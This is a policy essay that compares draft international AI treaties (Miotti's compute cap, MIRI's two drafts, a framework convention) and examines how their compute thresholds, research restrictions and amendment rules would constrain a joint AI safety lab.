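CERN's founding convention relies on a statement of purpose. Article II limits the organisation to fundamental research, bars military work and requires publication. Particle physicists seldom have a commercial reason to interpret that limit broadly, but the staff of an AI lab would. If their charter allowed only "safety research", they could argue that it let them train a frontier model in order to study its safety, which is how Anthropic justifies building Claude.

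A lab with "safety" in its name could still have a mandate that allows frontier development. In October 2023 a group of experts called for a treaty with compute thresholds, a compliance commission and a "CERN for AI safety", according to Content Engine's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023). Their open letter described the lab as a place to pool resources for AI safety, but also as a platform for "safe AI development". A lab that trained frontier models carefully could claim to be doing the latter.

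A purpose clause also does little to prevent accidents. The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons bans lasers designed specifically to cause blindness. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out that such wording would not stop anyone from making a blinding laser by mistake. Their draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants states to halt the development of superintelligence. They think developers could create superintelligence unintentionally, so their draft also forbids activities that bring it materially closer.

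A compute threshold is easier to check, because inspectors can estimate the size of a training run before it starts. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 is a precedent. It limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, so the two governments could argue about a measurement but not about what "large" meant. But a threshold ignores the purpose of a run, so a company building a product and a lab studying deception face the same limit.

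Lists of restricted research cover advances that thresholds miss, such as a new algorithm that gets more ability out of the same chips. Scher and colleagues compare their list to the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it, unless the government releases it. A list like this needs an office to interpret it, since researchers will constantly ask whether their work is restricted.

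Scher and colleagues would prefer a capability test, which would address the danger most directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Their definition of superintelligence covers any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, an ability no inspector could safely test. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so in practice it relies mostly on the compute threshold.

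Finally, a treaty can reserve training runs above a set threshold for one lab, as the MAGIC proposal does. But a run too dangerous for everyone else may be too dangerous for that lab as well. Supporters can reply that the lab's precautions make its runs safer. In that case the treaty should specify the precautions, since naming the lab does not guarantee them. If the threshold is low enough to leave a wide safety margin, governments will also want to cross it for their own medical or defence projects.

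### A compute cap with a research agency

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) drafted a treaty with two compute thresholds. States would ban systems above the "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers of systems between the "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP and the Moratorium Threshold would have to show that they followed national rules on matters such as security, risk assessment and outside audits. States would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of the compute used. Miotti drew on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and another 2023 draft, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation.

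The ban would cover possessing and using systems above the cap, as well as developing them. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download some of these, and safety researchers who cannot get access to closed models rely on them. Under Miotti's wording, a member state would have to forbid its researchers from keeping copies, so a rule meant to prevent dangerous training would also stop much of the white-box research on capable models.

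Miotti's definition of a floating-point operation counts only those that use 32-bit numbers. Developers now do most training at lower precision, with fewer bits per number, so a company could argue that most of its computation did not count. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by counting either the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

Under Article VI of Miotti's treaty, states would negotiate in good faith to create an international agency. The agency would enforce the treaty and research "highly powerful" AI systems, with the ultimate goal of learning how to control them. This is a mandate for a joint lab, but the article doesn't specify whether the agency could train a model above the cap. It arguably could, because the ban binds only states. But one could also argue that the agency's data centre would be on some state's territory, and that state would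 have a duty to enforce the ban there.

The agency would also adjust the thresholds. It could lift the moratorium if it obtained "compelling evidence" that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. So it would judge the results of its own research, and a favourable judgement would greatly expand its powers. The treaty requires no outside review of the evidence. Researchers would also probably struggle to get such evidence about superintelligence without coming close to building it.

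A framework convention would leave most of these choices until later. The Centre for International Governance Innovation's *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024) proposes a main treaty with shared principles on distributing AI's benefits, reducing global risks and using fair procedures for major decisions. Separate protocols, including one on global public safety and security, would contain the detailed commitments. The ban on blinding lasers is likewise a protocol to a wider convention on conventional weapons.

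This design would suit a joint lab whose mandate is likely to change. The states that wanted the lab could establish it by protocol without waiting for everyone else, and could later revise its mandate without reopening the main treaty. But governments might sign the principles, which require little of them, and never agree on a protocol.

### MIRI's two versions

MIRI has published its draft in two versions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a council of 15 states, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten others elected by the treaty's members. Scher and colleagues' version, from November 2025, would give control to a council initially made up of the United States and China. MIRI describes its numbers as best guesses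 and its authors as not well versed in international law, so small inconsistencies are unsurprising, but they still show where negotiators would have to be careful.

| | Miotti | MIRI's website version | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | National rules from 10²¹ FLOP; ban above 10²⁴, and on human-level AI at any size | Reports to the agency from 10²² FLOP; ban above 10²⁴ | American and Chinese approval from 10²² FLOP; ban above 10²⁴ |
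| Safety research | No definition; a future agency studies how to control powerful systems | No definition; possible exemptions for "safety evaluations"; voluntary funding for alignment and interpretability | No definition; possible exemptions for "safety evaluations"; no funding clause |
| Doubtful cases | States settle disputes peacefully among themselves | A research office interprets the rules; a majority of the council approves changes | A research office interprets the rules; the United States and China can each veto changes |
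| Changing the thresholds | Yearly review by the states; later, the agency adjusts them | The agency's head proposes; a majority of the council approves | The technical body's head proposes; the United States and China can each veto |
| Changing the main text | A yearly conference of states discusses changes | Any member state can block an amendment | The United States and China must agree |

Both MIRI versions ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect present algorithms to become dangerous, leaving some room for the algorithms to improve. They compare the limit to those in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which were so low that the naval powers had to scrap dozens of existing ships.

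Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100 chips would take about a week to reach the lower figure, so hobbyists would not cross it by accident. That assumes the chips run at their full theoretical speed; at 40 per cent of it, the run would take about 18 days. Sixteen chips is also the largest cluster anyone could keep outside a monitored facility. An owner who secretly used such a cluster for a forbidden run would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at full speed, or about five at the more realistic 40 per cent.

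Under the November version, a developer seeking approval would submit all its training code and data, along with an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse or ask for changes. The coalition's technical body could request copies of the model during training and halt the run if it saw worrying behaviour. The website version is more lenient, because a run would count as approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days. But the agency could extend that period as often as it liked, and the developer's only recourse would be to appeal.

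MIRI's draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that existed before the agreement. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, but inspectors can stop large modifications to them. People could keep using these models, which makes MIRI's draft much better for interpretability research than Miotti's. The small networks that interpretability researchers train would also usually fall below the thresholds. Those in Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope project took at most 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP each on average.

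### What the research list does to safety work

The compute thresholds would not stop developers from using compute more efficiently, so both MIRI versions also restrict research. The website version covers any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models that increases their abilities or makes AI more efficient to develop or use. It also covers training on scattered or ordinary computers, better AI chips and new ways to make them, and all research into approaches to AI other than machine learning.

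The last item would cover some work meant to make AI safer. A lab that thought neural networks were too hard to understand might look for a different kind of AI that it could prove safe, as MAGIC's researchers were supposed to do. The website version would restrict this research from the start, whatever its results.

Scher and colleagues' list is narrower, restricting only research that would "materially advance" superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. Improvements to training are restricted if they would significantly raise a general-purpose model's abilities or "dramatically" cut the compute it needs. Other approaches to AI are restricted only if they meet the same general test. The text explicitly permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling.

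Neither list expressly permits alignment or interpretability research. Most of it would probably be legal under the November version, because work that does not bring superintelligence closer falls outside the restrictions. But a drug researcher could point to a sentence that protects her work, while an alignment researcher would have to show that hers did not materially advance AI. That can be difficult, as the history of training on human feedback shows.

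A Research Controls division would sort restricted work into two classes. States would monitor "controlled" research and make it available to the division, while "banned" research would be illegal to fund, host, teach or publish. The division would also answer researchers' questions about the boundary. The draft sets no deadline for those answers and does not require any of the division's members to be alignment researchers.

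Inspectors would pay close attention to a safety lab. The division could interview people who used to do restricted research, track where they work, and place American and Chinese auditors inside projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research. An alignment lab that trained its own models and employed former company researchers would closely fit both descriptions.

A joint safety lab could also hire some of the AI researchers who would lose their jobs under a treaty. They would do work close to their skills, and governments would know where they were. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would put many AI researchers out of work, and they estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They cite as a model the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. Western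 governments had feared that these scientists, unemployed after the Soviet Union collapsed, would sell their skills to other countries.

Yet the November version provides no money for one. MIRI's website version allows states to contribute voluntarily to alignment and interpretability research. The corresponding article in the November version omits this, and the only research it requires the technical body to lead is on verifying how people use AI chips. Alignment research appears instead in an appendix that sketches how governments might introduce the agreement in stages but creates no budget. In the first stage they would fund international safety research, and in the fifth "the world" would direct its efforts towards solving alignment and other problems.

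The omission matters because the agreement could last for decades, until conditions are safe enough to lift it. Scher and colleagues suggest that these conditions might include several years of success in alignment research, expert agreement that the field's methods would work for superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They also mention a "globally-monitored AI development project" that proceeds with due caution. This is the only joint lab for frontier development that the document mentions, and no article creates it or describes its mandate.

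### Three test projects

Suppose a joint safety lab wants to train a 7-billion-parameter research model with 2.1 × 10²² FLOP, about as much compute as each model in the *Deep Ignorance* study took. Miotti's treaty would allow this if the lab followed national rules. Under either MIRI version, the training run would be just over the reporting threshold.

The November version would also restrict the lab's methods. Monitored runs may use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors would treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of forbidden research. This makes sense for a company training a product, but a safety lab often trains a model to test a new method. The draft counts the selection of training data as a method, so a new kind of data filter would need approval before the lab could test it at this scale. The lab could avoid the rule by training a model less than half as large, but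 it would learn less.

The definition of a training run includes large searches in which developers train many versions of a model to find good settings. Training fifty versions of the 7-billion-parameter model would use 1.05 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Each version would need approval if inspectors counted them separately, but the whole series would be illegal if they counted it as one search. A clear rule on when to add runs together would help the lab more than a slightly higher threshold.

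For the second project, suppose interpretability researchers study how a model learns and discover a way to train it with a third less compute. Miotti's treaty doesn't restrict such research, so they could publish the method, and states could respond by lowering the compute cap. The website version of MIRI's draft would restrict the method because it improves efficiency, however small the gain. Under the November version, the decision would depend on whether a third is a "dramatic" saving. A saving of that size equals a little over four months of ordinary improvement at the rate of progress Scher and colleagues assume. The Research Controls division could reasonably decide either way.

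Both MIRI versions allow for accidental discoveries like this one. Each member state would set up a secure channel for reporting and containing them. If the division classified the method as banned, the lab could not publish it, even in a paper that also explained how to detect deception. Researchers who expected this might stop measuring whether their methods speed up training. The lab's members would then have less of the evidence about spillover that they need to decide what to publish.

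The draft treaty relies on national agencies to warn researchers about the rules and punish violations. An intergovernmental lab would probably have legal immunity from its host country, so it is unclear whether any national agency could do either there. The lab's charter would have to bind it directly to the treaty's restrictions and specify who enforces them.

The third project is a frontier-scale model trained to study deception. If it used as much compute as Grok 4, its training would exceed the ban's threshold in all three drafts by a factor of 500. Miotti's agency might claim the right to train it, though the text is unclear. MIRI's versions are clearer, because Article IV lets the technical body or agency authorise exemptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities.

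The exemption fits this project badly. Safety evaluations normally test existing models, whereas the lab wants to train a new one. The organisation's head would also have to consider the activity safe. Deception studies are most useful on models that might deceive people in ways their developers do not yet understand, and such models would be especially hard to declare safe in advance. The lab would have a better chance of qualifying with a series of smaller models, or with an existing frontier model and a modest amount of further training.

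Under the November version, either the United States or China could veto the exemption without giving a reason. A government might do so because it thought the experiment was reckless, or because it feared the other side would learn more from the results.

### How a fixed threshold weakens

All three drafts measure danger by compute, but the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that it falls threefold each year. After a number of years, a run at the threshold would therefore match a larger run from the time of signing:

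equivalent compute at signing = threshold × (yearly improvement)^years

If training efficiency triples each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years after signing would achieve what took 27 times as much compute, or 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at signing. The rate is uncertain, so the table also shows slower and faster rates. The last column gives the time until a legal run could match one the size of Grok 4's.

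| Yearly improvement | Equivalent after 3 years (FLOP) | Equivalent after 5 years (FLOP) | Years to match Grok 4's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 9.0 |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 5.7 |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10²⁷ | 3.5 |

If algorithms improved threefold in the year after Scher and colleagues published their draft in November 2025, a training run at its compute limit can now achieve what took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP then. DeepSeek-V3 used that much compute, so the margin they left below that model has disappeared before any state has signed the draft.

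Progress is not steady either. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2. That equals nearly two years of progress. Governments would have time to respond to a gradual decline in the compute needed, but a jump this large could make the threshold obsolete between two meetings.

The research restrictions are supposed to slow this erosion, so Scher and colleagues consider them necessary despite disliking them. They admit that some progress may continue anyway. The technical body could get a better idea of how much by testing the models from monitored runs and comparing their abilities with the compute they used.

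Lowering the threshold would keep the permitted level of ability roughly constant, but it would also restrict some safety research. The threshold would have to fall threefold a year, from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP after three years. After three and a half years, the ban would cover the 7-billion-parameter research model. This would be consistent, because that model would by then be about as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP at signing. But the lab would need an exemption to continue an inexpensive experiment.

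The limit on unmonitored chips would also have to fall, from sixteen H100s today to the equivalent of about 0.6 of one after three years, which is close to the power of computers that individuals own. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. Lowering the thresholds can therefore work for some years, but it can't replace control over research indefinitely.

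A training threshold also doesn't limit what existing models can do. Scher and colleagues wrote that just running the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to bring superintelligence much closer. But agents like those that found alignment fixes for Chen and colleagues in 2026 could also look for ways to improve capabilities. All their computation before the final training run would count as use of an existing model. Inspectors would have to examine what the agents were working on, which is much more intrusive than counting operations.

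### Who could change the mandate

A lab's limits need to change as the technology does, but if they are easy to change, a safety lab could become a frontier developer without much debate. The Chemical Weapons Convention separates amendments, which are difficult to make, from technical changes, which are easier. Both MIRI versions adopt this distinction and treat the compute thresholds as technical.

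In MIRI's website version, this makes it easier to let everyone train larger models than to let a single supervised lab do so. If the agency's head proposes changing a threshold, a majority of the council members present and voting can approve the change. Ten of the 15 members make a quorum, so if only ten attended, six could raise the threshold for the ban worldwide. An exemption for one safety project would need two-thirds of the council, or ten members.

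The November version gives the United States and China a veto over both decisions. That prevents a small majority from loosening the rules, but it also makes them hard to tighten. The head of the technical body can lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it. If they disagree, the old threshold returns, and the rules would weaken without a vote as algorithms improve. Review conferences every three years would not help much, since with algorithms improving threefold a year, the threshold would lose most of its force between conferences.

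Drafters could reverse the default by lowering the threshold on a fixed schedule unless the members agreed to stop. Governments would then have to defend each delay. A safety lab would need some protection from the schedule, such as a fixed yearly allowance of compute for monitored experiments. The members could make the allowance harder to raise than to lower, to keep the lab from gradually acquiring a development mandate through small exceptions.

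The research list has a similar ambiguity. In the November version, the governance article lists the parts of the agreement that the technical body may propose to change, but omits the article on restricted research. The restricted research article nevertheless allows the body to modify the categories of restricted research, and the emergency procedure covers them too. A government that opposed a change could argue that it required a full amendment. Negotiators would have to resolve this before signing, because the dispute would probably arise over a discovery that was already valuable to someone.

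The members would almost certainly need an amendment to create the globally monitored development project, since Article I forbids any activity that materially advances superintelligence. A single member could block the amendment under the website version, but under the November version the United States and China could adopt it by themselves, and the other members could only make recommendations. The two governments could then turn a worldwide ban into an exclusive mandate for a lab they designed. A country that objected could withdraw after a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.
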